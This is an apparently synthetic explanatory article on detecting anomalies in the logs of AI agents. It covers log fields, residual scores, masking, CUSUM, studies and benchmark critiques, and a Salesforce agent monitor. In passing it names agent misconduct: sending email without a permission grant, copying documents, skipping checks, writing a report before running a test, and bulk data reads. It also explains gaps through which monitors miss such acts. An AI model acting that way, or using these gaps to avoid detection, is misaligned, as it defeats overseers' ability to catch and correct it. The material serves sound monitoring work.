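# Anomaly detection in AI system logs when the system's normal behaviour changes

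## What an AI system's log records and what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection is the search for events that depart from a system's normal behaviour. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and factories to find failing machines. In 1986, Dorothy Denning proposed using it to detect computer intrusions, and operators of AI systems now apply it to their own logs. A log is the stored record of what an AI system received, did and returned, with times and identifiers. A busy system logs far more than anyone can read, so operators use statistics to pick out the few events a person should look at.

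The method needs a fairly stable notion of normal, but an AI system's normal behaviour can change when operators replace the model, rewrite its instructions, add tools or change settings. Any such change is an update, and the system between two updates is a version. After an update, behaviour that used to be strange may be routine, and vice versa. It is then unclear what to compare a new event with, and the answer depends partly on what the log contains.

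### One session, line by line

Many of these systems are agents: AI models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or code. One run of an agent on one task or conversation is a session. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a firm whose agent summarises a folder of documents and emails documents to people outside. Zhao invented the email records for teaching. With an equally invented run-up, a whole session looks like this:

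| Time | Event | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01:30 | User request | Session identifier; user (alvarez); the text of the request |
| 10:01:31 | Model call | Agent and version (doc-agent 2.4.1); model; 1,900 tokens in, 45 out |
| 10:01:33 | Tool call | read_folder, with the folder's name |
| 10:01:34 | Tool result | The text of four documents; no error |
| 10:01:35 | Model call | 21,000 tokens in, 650 out |
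| 10:02:11 | Permission | Grant g-5531: alvarez approves this recipient and this attachment |
| 10:02:14 | Tool call | send_email, with the recipient, the attachment's fingerprint and the grant number |
| 10:02:15 | Tool result | Delivery confirmed by the mail gateway |

The request links the session to a person. Its identifier should appear on every later line, because a server handles many sessions at once and their lines are mixed together in the log.

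The log entry for a model call contains what the software sent to the model and what came back, with the size of each in tokens, the word fragments that models process. The second call is much larger than the first because its input includes the text of the documents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an open standard for naming such fields, defines one field for the model the software requested (gpt-4 in its examples) and another for the model that responded (gpt-4-0613). A provider can put a new model behind an old name, and the second field may be the only trace of the update in the operator's log.

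A tool call has a name and arguments, which are the values the agent passes to the tool. OpenTelemetry gives a location and a date as example arguments. Most of a call's meaning is often in its arguments. For example, the tool name is send_email whether the message goes to the firm's lawyer or to a newspaper.

The permission line comes from an authorization server, which issues permissions, called grants. This grant covers one recipient and one file, which the server identifies by a fingerprint that changes if the file does. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a fuller entry for a tool call, adding the step of the agent's plan that the call belongs to and the version of the policy that allowed it. An investigator could then find which calls used a given grant after the plan changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers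 also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected.

### Where the records come from and what they leave out

Developers can log these events from inside the agent by wrapping the functions that call the model and the tools, so that each call writes a record as it runs. They can also log from outside, using a gateway between the agent and its tools that records whatever passes through. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and found that most logging designs work from the inside and few combine the two methods. Records made inside the agent give detailed context, such as which agent acted and at which step, but they miss anything that happens outside the instrumented software. A gateway catches actions that the agent's own software failed to log, but somebody must work out which agent and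 session each action belongs to.

The choice also determines who writes the evidence. In Zhao's example, the agent's log, the authorization server's log and the mail gateway's log each have a different writer, so an auditor can check them against one another. An auditor who has only the agent's log cannot tell from it whether an event went unrecorded. Digital signatures don't solve this, because they protect only the entries that were recorded.

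Wang and colleagues found that logs usually include inputs, outputs, timings and costs, but include reasoning, permissions and links between cooperating agents less consistently. A trace can list every tool call, for instance, but omit the policy version that allowed it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Traces of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, and independent validation of the result in four. The audit covered only public descriptions, so companies may keep better records in private.

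Anomalies are harder to detect across updates when the log omits optional fields. OpenTelemetry makes the text of messages and the system instructions opt-in, partly because they may contain sensitive information, and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Instructions and tools are among the things operators change most easily, so a log built on the defaults may show that an agent began to behave differently but not that it had just received new instructions. The log can also record the agent's version, but this helps only if the operator fills in the field and changes it with every update.

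Log records can also change when the agent's behaviour does not, for example when an operator switches to a newer edition of the OpenTelemetry conventions. These conventions are still in development, and software that follows an older edition is meant to keep the older names until its operator opts in to the new ones. Converting all records to one format only partly solves this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, records from different sources can have the same structure but different meanings.

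*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Under an amending regulation adopted in July 2026, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

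### Anomaly, outlier, drift and harm

Suppose the document agent makes an average of 12 tool calls per session, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) of 3. If the prediction for each session is that average, a session with 30 calls has a residual (the observed value minus the predicted one) of 18, which is six times the standard deviation. That session is an outlier, meaning an observation whose residual is large compared with the usual spread of residuals.

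Some outliers occur by chance. If the counts follow a bell curve, about one session in 370 will fall three or more standard deviations from the average. An operator with 10,000 sessions a day should then expect about 27 such outliers daily, even when the system is working properly.

An anomaly is an event that departs from expected behaviour, whether or not it is harmful. The baseline (the data and the model fitted to them) defines what is expected. Anomalies often appear as outliers, but only if someone has measured the right quantity. In Zhao's example, another email went to press@example.net. The agent's log recorded a confirmation from the chat window but no grant, and the authorization server had no grant that covered the message. The session that sent this email differed from the first session in its recipient and its missing grant, but it could match the first in tool calls, tokens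 and duration. A detector that used only those three numbers would therefore give it an ordinary score.

Drift and abrupt change are changes in the whole stream of sessions. Drift is a gradual change in the distribution of behaviour. For example, the average session might grow from 12 calls to 15 over four months as users bring longer documents. In an abrupt change, the average is 12 on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and the operator can check that date against the record of updates. Drift has no single date to check, and the older sessions may no longer be in the log by the time anyone notices it.

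Harmful behaviour injures someone or breaks a rule meant to prevent injury, regardless of how often it occurs or how it compares with a baseline. Research on agents does not always distinguish harm from anomaly. Nine of the 90 studies surveyed by Wang and colleagues detect anomalies in agents' runs, defined in the survey as departures from normal or expected behaviour. Five of the nine look for safety risks, two for failed runs and two for both. Some of these detectors compare a run with earlier runs, while others use a language model to judge it against the task or a safety requirement. The second approach can flag a typical run, so its results are weak evidence of whether the run was unusual.

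Anomalies also differ in how much of the log one must read to notice them. A single event can be enough, such as an agent requesting 40,000 customer records in one call when it normally fetches a few dozen at a time.

A contextual anomaly is an event that is unusual only because of its context. For example, an agent for office staff might read the payroll database whenever someone asks about a payslip. If it reads the same database while booking a meeting room, the tool call may be identical to thousands of normal ones, and only the user's request makes it anomalous. Detecting this requires a log that includes the text of requests.

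A collective anomaly is a group of events that is abnormal even though each event is normal on its own. For example, an agent might search for a file forty times in nearly the same words and find nothing each time. One detector in the survey looks for this pattern by checking for repeated sequences of calls and measuring how similar their contents are. Scoring whole sessions helps detect such loops, which is one reason to make the session the usual unit. It does not help when the group is spread over several sessions, such as when an agent copies one page of a confidential report in each of fifty conversations.

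### Three hard cases

A company's finance agent prepares the annual audit. It opens every invoice, runs for nine hours and reads archives that it touches on no other day. This is the year's most extreme session by every measure in the log, and it is entirely proper. It is a harmless anomaly, because an anomaly is a departure from what the baseline predicts, and the baseline did not predict the audit even though the finance director expected it. The audit would stop being an anomaly if the operator built its date into the baseline, which takes either a person who knows the calendar or a log that goes back to the last audit. A company that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum that European law requires will not have last year's audit to compare with.

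The reverse case, a policy violation that isn't an anomaly, is worse. Zhao's firm has a policy that a person must approve a grant before any email with an attachment leaves the firm. Suppose somebody set the system up wrongly, and from the first day every such email has gone out after a click in the chat window, without a grant. Every one of those emails breaks the policy, and some may expose a client's papers, but none is an anomaly because the baseline consists of emails sent this way. More data would only make the pattern look more normal. The detector might even flag the first email sent with a valid grant. A rule that checks each email against the authorization server's log would catch the fault from a single email. Anomaly detection can't replace such rules, and a lack of alerts is poor evidence that an agent is behaving well.

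The last case comes from updates. A new version of the document agent makes one extra tool call in every session, so the average rises from 12 to 13 calls while the standard deviation stays at 3. No session stands out, because the shift is only a third of a standard deviation. If the operator flags sessions more than three standard deviations from the old average, and the counts follow a bell curve, the share flagged rises from about 2.7 to about 4.3 per thousand. The extra flagged sessions have changed no more than the others, so someone who reads flagged sessions one at a time could easily miss the overall shift.

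The change is clear in the average. Over 1,000 sessions, the random error of the average is 3 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.095, so a rise of one call is more than ten times what chance would usually produce. The distribution has changed, abruptly if the update reached all users at once, but that does not make every session an anomaly. The right comparison is between versions.

The comparison doesn't show whether the extra call is a fault. The agent may be checking the recipient's address before it sends an email, which would be an improvement, or it may be copying each document to a place where it doesn't belong. Either would add the same number of calls. An anomaly, like a shift in an average, is a reason to examine the records. Finding a fault also requires a rule or a harm to judge the behaviour against, and records complete enough to support the judgement.

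## Residuals: scoring an event by its distance from what was expected

Most statistical detectors follow the same five steps. An operator chooses a quantity to measure, such as the number of tool calls in a session, and builds a baseline that predicts it. For each new session, software computes the residual, divides it by the usual spread of such residuals, and compares the result with a limit. The division gives the standardised residual:

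z = (observed − expected) / spread

The spread is usually the standard deviation of the baseline's residuals. Dividing each residual by it puts quantities with different units on one scale, so an operator can compare an unusual number of tokens with an unusual number of seconds. Operators commonly start with a limit of 3 and can adjust it to suit the number of events their reviewers have time to read.

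### Choosing the prediction

Suppose a customer-service agent makes 8 tool calls per session on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A session with 15 calls has a z-score of (15 − 8) / 2 = 3.5. If the counts follow a bell curve, only about one session in 2,100 falls that far from the average, so most operators would want to see it.

Now suppose the customer had asked for a refund. The agent has to find the order, check the payment and read the refund policy, so refund sessions take 12 calls on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The same session then has z = (15 − 12) / 3 = 1, which is unremarkable. Context can also make a session look more anomalous. A refund that takes only 3 calls, perhaps because the agent skipped a check, scores −2.5 against the general average and −3 against the average for refunds. Finer predictions are each based on less data, since an operator who separates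 refunds by country and product may have only a handful of sessions from which to estimate each average.

A prediction can also come from a formula. An analyst might fit a straight line that predicts tool calls from the number of items in the customer's order. The residuals from such a line do not all have the same spread, even when the underlying noise is the same everywhere, because a point far from the centre of the data pulls the line towards itself and so shrinks its own residual. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the residual of a point at x has standard deviation σ√(1 − h), where h is the point's leverage:

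h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of points and x̄ is the average of their x values. For five sessions with orders of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 items, h is 0.2 at four items and 0.92 at ten. If σ is one call, a residual of one call is 1.1 times its standard deviation at four items and 3.5 times at ten. A residual divided by its own standard deviation is called a studentised residual, after "Student", the pen name of the statistician William Gosset.

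For a session that wasn't used to fit the line, the residual's spread is larger than σ because the line itself is uncertain, especially far from the centre. The spread is σ√(1 + h), or about 1.4 calls at ten items. Software that scores live sessions against an older baseline needs this formula.

### Masking

An outlier can escape detection when it is included in the baseline used to score it, a problem statisticians call masking. Suppose nine sessions make 7, 8, 8, 9, 7, 8, 9, 8 and 40 tool calls. The 40 is obviously unusual, but it raises the mean to 11.6 and the standard deviation to 10.7. It is therefore only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and a limit of 3 would miss it.

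A larger outlier would not score higher. If eight counts are 0 and the ninth is M, the mean is M/9 and the standard deviation is M/3, so the ninth count scores (8M/9) / (M/3) = 2.67 whatever the size of M. In general, a value in a set of n can lie at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the set's mean. A limit of 3 therefore cannot flag anything until there are at least eleven sessions, which is a problem just after an update, when the new version has produced only a few.

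One remedy is to leave out the session under test when estimating the average and the spread. This gives the externally studentised residual, which is about 40 for the session with a value of 40. But the method fails when there are two outliers. If one of the 8s were also a 40, each would still inflate the spread used to judge the other, and both would score 2.3.

The median and the median absolute deviation are less affected by outliers. The median of the nine original counts is 8. Their distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 32, and the median of those distances is 1. Multiplying this by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-curve data, so the 40 scores 32 / 1.48, or about 22. With two 40s, both still score about 22. The method works even when almost half of the data are outliers. But if more than half of the sessions have exactly 8 calls, the median absolute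 deviation is zero and the score is undefined, so an operator has to set a minimum spread by hand.

### Several quantities at once

A session can be normal in every measurement but abnormal in their combination. Suppose the customer-service agent writes an average of 2,000 tokens per session, with a standard deviation of 500, and that sessions with more calls usually have more tokens, with a correlation of 0.9. A session with 12 calls and 3,000 tokens is two standard deviations above average in both. If it had only 1,000 tokens, it would be just as far from each average but more unusual, because the agent rarely makes so many calls while writing so few tokens.

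The Mahalanobis distance, after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, separates the two. For two quantities with standardised residuals z₁ and z₂ and correlation r, it is the square root of

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

The first session has D = 2.1 and the second has D = 8.9. For any number of quantities, D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x holds the observed values, μ holds the expected values, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each quantity varies and how each pair varies together. With a single quantity, D is the absolute value of z.

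A limit chosen for one quantity flags more normal sessions when the distance covers several. With bell-curve data, 0.27% of normal sessions exceed a distance of 3 on one quantity, but 1.1% exceed it on two, and keeping the 0.27% rate requires raising the limit to about 3.4. The data requirements grow faster than the limit. For 20 quantities, the covariance matrix contains 210 separate numbers that must all be estimated from the baseline, and outliers in the baseline can distort them just as the 40 distorted the standard deviation.

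### Sequences and surprise

Tool names have no average, so an operator cannot subtract one from another. The operator can instead use a model that gives a probability to each possible next step and measure how improbable the actual step was. The usual measure is surprise:

surprise = −log₂(predicted probability)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A step with probability 0.5 scores 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. If the customer-service agent looks up an order (probability 0.5), reads the refund policy (0.25) and then calls a tool that exports the customer list (0.001), the three steps score 1, 2 and about 10 bits.

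The sum, 13 bits, is the surprise of the whole sequence, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Sums grow with length, so a long ordinary session can score higher than a short strange one. An average can hide one strange step in a long session. If twenty steps score 1 bit each and one scores 10 bits, the average is only 1.4 bits. A detector meant to catch single bad actions should therefore also record the highest score of any step in the session.

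An event can have high surprise without being unusual. When the agent picks one of 1,000 equally likely help articles, every choice carries about 10 bits. The equivalent of a residual is the actual surprise minus the expected surprise, which is the average under the model's probabilities at that step. For the articles, the expected surprise is also about 10 bits, so the difference is zero. For the export, suppose the agent chooses among four tools with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.249 and 0.001, and the export is the least likely. The expected surprise is then about 1.5 bits, and the export exceeds it by about 8.5.

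A model that only counts past events assigns probability zero, and therefore infinite surprise, to any step that never occurred in the baseline. Analysts avoid this by reserving a little probability for unseen events. The amount they reserve determines the score of every tool that an update adds.

### Small shifts that last

A limit on single sessions is slow to reveal a modest change that affects all of them. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed for factory inspection in the 1950s, adds up small residuals over time:

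S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The allowance k drains the sum a little at each step, so random ups and downs cancel out, and the sum never falls below zero. An alarm sounds when S passes a limit. With k = 0.5 and a limit of 5, here is the customer-service agent after a change that makes it call more tools:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 10 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
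| z | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| S | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes at the seventh session, although no session scored above 2. If scores are independent and follow a bell curve, this CUSUM takes about 10 sessions on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, while a rule that flags any single session above 3 takes about 44. When nothing has changed, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 930 sessions and the single-session rule about once in 740.

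One false alarm per 930 sessions is still too many for a service with 10,000 sessions a day, which would get about eleven. Feeding the CUSUM one average per hour, divided by the spread of such averages, would cut that to one about every 39 days. Operators usually set k to half the shift they want to catch, and they need a second sum, with the sign of z reversed, to catch falls. Neither sum can distinguish a change in the agent from a wrong prediction. If the true average was already 10 when the baseline predicted 8, S rises by about 0.5 per session from the start.

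### Predicting spacecraft telemetry

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory faced these problems with telemetry, the readings of temperature, power and other conditions that a spacecraft sends to Earth. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector with a separate model for each telemetry channel. Each model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward along a sequence. It predicts the channel's next value from its last 250 values and a coarse record of the commands sent to the craft. The commands supply context, as the refund request did above. For example, a jump in power use may be normal just after a command to switch on an instrument.

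The detector takes the size of each residual and smooths it over time, since even a good model mispredicts sudden changes that are perfectly normal. It then tries limits between 2.5 and 10 standard deviations above the mean smoothed error and picks the one that maximises

(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (a + q²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, Δμ and Δσ are the amounts by which they fall when the errors above the limit are taken out, a is the number of errors taken out, and q is the number of separate runs they form. This turns masking to advantage. In the nine counts above, removing the 40 cuts the mean by 31% and the standard deviation by 93%, so a limit just below 40 would win easily. The denominator discourages limits that flag too much. A final pruning step ranks the flagged runs by their peaks and withdraws those at the bottom that no drop of at least 13% separates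 from ordinary noise.

Hundman and colleagues tested the detector on 105 anomalies they had labelled by hand from incident reports about the SMAP satellite and the Curiosity rover. The detector found 80.0% of them, and 87.5% of its alarms were correct. Without pruning, it found 84.8%, but only 48.9% of its alarms were correct. A limit based on the bell curve matched the 87.5% figure but found only 66.7% of the anomalies; the smoothed errors failed a test for bell-curve shape in every channel. The detector found fewer of the rover's anomalies than the satellite's (69.4% against 85.5%), partly because the rover did things that were missing from the limited training data. Much the same problem arises when an AI agent gets new instructions and does things that its detector's training data doesn't include.

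The precision figure overstates how precise the system would be in normal use, as Hundman and colleagues acknowledge. They examined only about five days around each known anomaly, which treats every channel as if it had a fault every five days, and they left out the channels that were healthy at the time. In a pilot that began in October 2017, the system monitored more than 700 channels and over a million values a day. It found several confirmed anomalies, but false alarms remained a major obstacle to adoption, and even a couple could discourage engineers from using it.

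### Predicting the next log entry

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to text logs. *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023) credits DeepLog as the first deep-learning method for this task. DeepLog reduces each log line to a key, the fixed part of the message, so that "Took 10 seconds to build instance" and "Took 12 seconds to build instance" share one key. An LSTM takes the last ten keys and assigns each possible next key a probability. If the actual key is not among the nine most probable, DeepLog flags the line. A second set of models predicts the variable parts, such as the number of seconds, and flags a line whose residual is too large.

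The main test used logs from a distributed file system, HDFS, with 29 keys. DeepLog learned from 4,855 normal sessions and examined 553,366 normal and 15,200 abnormal ones. It raised 833 false alarms and missed 619 anomalies, for an F-measure of 96%. The F-measure combines precision with recall, the share of anomalies that a detector finds. A much simpler model, which only counted which key tends to follow which, raised 1,360 false alarms and missed 739 anomalies. The neural network did better, but the logs were so regular that counting alone found most of the anomalies.

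The top-nine rule is cruder than surprise because it ignores how improbable an accepted candidate is. DeepLog's top prediction was correct for 88.9% of normal lines, so the ninth candidate was often very improbable, but a line that matched it would still count as normal. Du and colleagues chose nine as a compromise between missed anomalies and false alarms.

Their experiment on learning from mistakes is more relevant to changing systems. Many keys in the logs of the Blue Gene/L supercomputer appear only during certain periods, so later logs contain keys that are missing from early training data. After training on the first 1% of normal entries, DeepLog flagged 40.1% of the later normal entries. Du and colleagues then assumed that a user reports every false alarm, and they updated DeepLog's weights after each report to make the new pattern more probable. The false-alarm rate fell to 1.7%,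 and precision rose from 16% to 82%, with no anomalies missed.

This result is impressive, but it relied on a simulated user that judged every false alarm correctly. Blue Gene/L has about 4.4 million normal entries, so a 1.7% false alarm rate means roughly 75,000 false alarms. Real reviewers would tire long before judging that many, and if they mistakenly reported a real fault as a false alarm, the model would learn to accept it.

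### What the critics of the benchmarks found

High scores on public data encouraged researchers to build many similar detectors. Two later studies showed that many of those scores were weak evidence of how well the detectors would work in practice.

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular collections of numerical series, including the spacecraft data of Hundman and colleagues. They found that many anomalies were trivially easy to detect, some test series consisted largely of anomalies, labels were often wrong, and anomalies tended to come near the end of a series, where a detector could find them by guessing. In a collection from Yahoo, a single line of code solved 316 of 367 series. The line checks whether the latest change in value exceeds a recent average by some multiple of the recent standard deviation, which is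 close to the z formula at the start of this section. Wu and Keogh used the labels to choose the best settings for each series, so comparing the line with a working detector would be unfair. But its success means that the data can't be used to show that a neural network is necessary.

The label errors could even reverse a ranking of detectors. In a series of New York taxi rides, the labelled anomalies were a marathon, three holidays and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that stood out as much, including Independence Day and a street protest, so a detector that found those would have lost points. In one rover channel, a signal froze three times, but only one freeze was labelled. This may be because Hundman and colleagues kept only one example when several anomalies looked alike, but a detector that found all three would still lose points. Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning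 these collections and published a replacement in which each series has exactly one anomaly.

Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, re-examined DeepLog and four other models. Some earlier studies had shuffled the log before dividing it into training and test data, which let a model learn from events that happened after the ones it was tested on. On Blue Gene/L data, DeepLog's F-measure fell from 0.927 with shuffling to 0.426 when it was trained only on earlier data. In the second case, it still found nearly all the anomalies but also flagged 56% of the normal hours, largely because it treats any new kind of log entry as an anomaly. New kinds of entry are common in maintained software. Le and Zhang cite a study of Microsoft online services in which 30.3% of logs had changed in the latest version.

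Two models that had learned from labelled anomalies as well as normal data did better, scoring 0.967 and 0.908 on the same test. Both compare the meaning of log messages, so they can match a reworded message to its original. But they need many labelled anomalies, which most operators lack, and they are sensitive to labelling errors. On the HDFS logs, mislabelling 1% of the training data cut their F-measures by more than a third.

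Le and Zhang also showed how much the scores depend on the share of anomalies in the test. On HDFS, DeepLog's F-measure was 0.978 when 15% of sessions were abnormal and 0.640 when 0.1% were. On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, it flagged all 40 test hours, although only eight contained anomalies, so its alarms were useless despite perfect recall. Le and Zhang therefore recommend also reporting specificity, the share of normal cases that a detector does not flag, which was zero here.

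These criticisms changed how careful researchers run their tests, but not everyone has followed. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a newer detector for time series, still warns against bad labels and inflated scores. It uses a corrected benchmark and does not use "point adjustment", a convention that counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any one point in it.

### Log anomaly detection in 2026

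Research has since moved towards large language models. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that use these models, or their smaller predecessors, to analyse logs. Most appeared in 2024 and 2025, with few before 2023, and about two thirds of the work concerns anomaly detection or the parsing of log lines. Researchers use language models because they can match differently worded messages that mean the same thing, which DeepLog could not do. However, labels are still scarce and log formats still change over time. An outdated parser may split one event into several apparently new ones, which a detector then flags. Language models also add costs, delays and privacy problems, and they sometimes produce made-up explanations.

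*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) reports a small experiment with 75 login scenarios staged on a test network. It compared three language models with the statistical detector in OpenSearch and the fixed rules of Wazuh, a security product. The best language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, classified 89.3% of the scenarios correctly, compared with 49.3% for OpenSearch and 52.0% for Wazuh. Of 20 borderline attacks, Llama caught 80%, OpenSearch 15% and Wazuh 20%.

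The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. The published rates imply that 51 of the 75 scenarios were anomalous, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 68% and beaten both conventional tools. The language models also had an advantage unrelated to residuals, because their instructions listed seven signs of suspicious behaviour to look for, whereas OpenSearch could only measure departures from earlier activity. Llama seems to have raised two false alarms among the 24 normal scenarios. That sample is too small to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate a service with 10,000 normal sessions a day would produce more than 800 false alarms.

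## Measuring normal behaviour in the logs of AI agents

An agent's session gives a detector much more to work with than a login does. The agent may call its model and tools dozens of times, and each call has a time, a size, arguments and a result. Before anyone can compute a residual, the operator has to decide which of these quantities are worth predicting. These are common choices, each with a fault it may reveal and a harmless cause that would look the same in the log:

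| Quantity | Possible fault | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tool calls | An agent stuck in a loop, or one that skips a check | A harder or easier task |
| Order of tool calls | An agent that writes its report before running the test | A model that plans its work differently |
| Share of a database read | Bulk copying of records | An annual audit |
| Fields never read before | Use of the agent for something its owner did not intend | A new kind of request |
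| Time of day and duration | A stolen account, or a tool that has stopped responding | Users in another time zone, or a slow server |
| Tokens in and out | A long text that an attacker has slipped into a document | Longer instructions from the operator |
| Refusals | A user testing what the agent will agree to do | A new model that refuses more often |
| Errors | An agent trying tools it has no permission to use | A tool whose interface has changed |

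The amount of data read is the simplest behaviour to score. Salesforce's customer guide *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* describes an invented employee who views an average of 99 rows of customer data a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44. Shortly before leaving for another company, she views 4,151 rows in one day, which gives a z-score of (4,151 − 99) / 36.44, or about 111. Row counts can mislead because 250 rows may be a whole table or a tiny part of one. Dividing the count by the size of the table gives the share read, which helps to distinguish an agent that looks up one customer from one that copies the whole customer list.

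On the same day, Martin opens customer-support cases for the first time. A z-score isn't useful here because her history contains no cases to average. The sample detector instead checks whether the account has ever opened that type of record. This check is useful only once the account has some history, because every type of record is new at first.

The guide's sample code sets an account's z-score to zero if the account's spread is zero, which can cause missed alerts for software. A scheduled program that reads exactly 500 rows every day has a spread of zero, so it could read 500,000 one night without triggering the rule. A minimum spread avoids this, as it does with the median absolute deviation.

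Token counts are easy to log but change for many reasons. The software usually resends the operator's instructions with every model call, so adding 500 tokens of instructions adds 4,000 tokens to a session with eight calls. Every session then uses more tokens than predicted, even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

Refusals and errors are yes-or-no events, so it makes sense to predict their rate. If 2% of sessions normally contain a refusal, 500 sessions should contain about 10, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 3.1. Twenty would be 3.2 standard deviations above expectation. If all twenty come from one user, that user may be testing the agent's limits, but if they come from twenty users, the agent may have changed. Refusals are harder to count than errors because a failed tool call normally has an error status in the log, while a refusal is ordinary text that a person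 or another model has to recognise.

### How agents differ from people and ordinary software

Security teams developed many of these measures to watch people, and some of them work badly for agents. In Salesforce's example, 11 requests in 58 seconds trigger an alert for Martin, but an agent could easily work at that speed all day. The guide describes ordinary users as active in business hours and rarely at weekends, while accounts that connect one program to another run steadily day and night. Many agents also run at all hours, so activity at 3 a.m. is weak evidence that something is wrong. But an agent that only answers employees' questions is active when they are working, so a burst of sessions from it at night would be as odd as one from a person.

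Ordinary software behaves more repetitively than an agent and usually produces an error code when it fails. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) that an agent given the same request, model and instructions can take different routes, and that it can go wrong without an error appearing in the log.

An agent may also have several correct routes through a task. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinic's agent that helps a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress. The agent can consult the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order. With five departments, there would be 120 possible orders. A detector that stored whole routes and flagged every new one would keep raising false alarms for a long time.

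The data an agent accesses can be much easier to predict than the steps it takes. An agent that books meetings may word its answers and order its steps differently each time, yet never need the payroll table. An employee's work is usually more varied. Salesforce's security team relied on this difference between agents and employees when it built a detector for its customers' agents.

### Thirty alerts from 1.8 million prompts

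Salesforce runs Agentforce, a platform on which customers build their own agents. In the conference talk *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, two of the company's data scientists, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), presented a detector that reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading any of the prompts. Most of the details here come from third-party notes on the talk's transcript, published under the same title.

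More than 12,000 agents are active on Salesforce's platform each day. Each has its own instructions and tools, so no single set of rules can describe what they should all do. Salesforce also can't inspect the prompts, because they are customer data. The team therefore measured what the agents did, mainly which tools they called and which data they read. This can catch problems that filtering text would miss, since a prompt that looks harmless can still lead an agent to read records the user should not have.

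The detector compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. Suppose a sales manager asks a meeting-booking agent for help and the agent reads 2,000 contacts. That might be normal for the manager, who often exports lists, and for the company, which has a large sales department, but it would be very strange for an agent that normally reads five. According to the notes, profiles of agents within an organisation produced far fewer false alarms than profiles of users alone, because agents' behaviour is more constrained.

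The detector combines the three deviations into one priority, on the reasoning that all three rarely occur together by chance. If each baseline independently flagged 1% of normal sessions, all three would flag only one normal session in a million. The real benefit must be smaller, because the three scores come from the same session and are not independent. One large but legitimate export can raise them all.

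The features that worked were fairly simple. Some measured breadth, such as the number of database calls in a session and the share of the available data that the agent read. Others measured sensitivity by how rarely agents read a given column, whether it held personal data, and whether this agent had read it before. The software scored each feature in standard deviations from a baseline that it extended every day.

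The team also tried scoring the complexity of each database query, because it expected data thieves to need complicated queries. It abandoned the score because the agent writes the queries on this platform, so the score mostly reflected the agent's design rather than the user's intent. The premise was also doubtful, since a very simple query can retrieve an entire customer list. Another early design combined several tables to add context to each query. Switching to a single table cut the model's retraining time by two thirds.

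The team first had to fix the logs. Early engineering logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it, so nobody could tell a heavy user from a compromised agent.

Each new agent produces noisy alerts for about its first 14 days, while the software collects data for its baseline. Rittinghouse and Huang advised security teams to plan for this period, because analysts who get many false alarms on the first day may stop trusting the detector. The software builds its baselines overnight, and detection takes 12 to 24 hours. That is soon enough to catch someone who copies a few records every day for weeks, but too late to stop an agent that exports a database in ten minutes. The team plans to score sessions as they run and to end the most extreme ones automatically, after testing the system with staged attacks.

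The ratio of 60,000 prompts to one alert doesn't measure accuracy, because it leaves out how many alerts mattered and how many attacks went unnoticed. The team was still building a process for recording whether past alerts had been right. Operators can also change the number of alerts by moving the limit, and the speakers recommended tuning a detector to produce the desired number. Chance alone could produce a similar figure. If each of 12,000 agents got one score a day and the scores followed a bell curve, a limit of 3 would flag about 32 agents a day that had nothing wrong.

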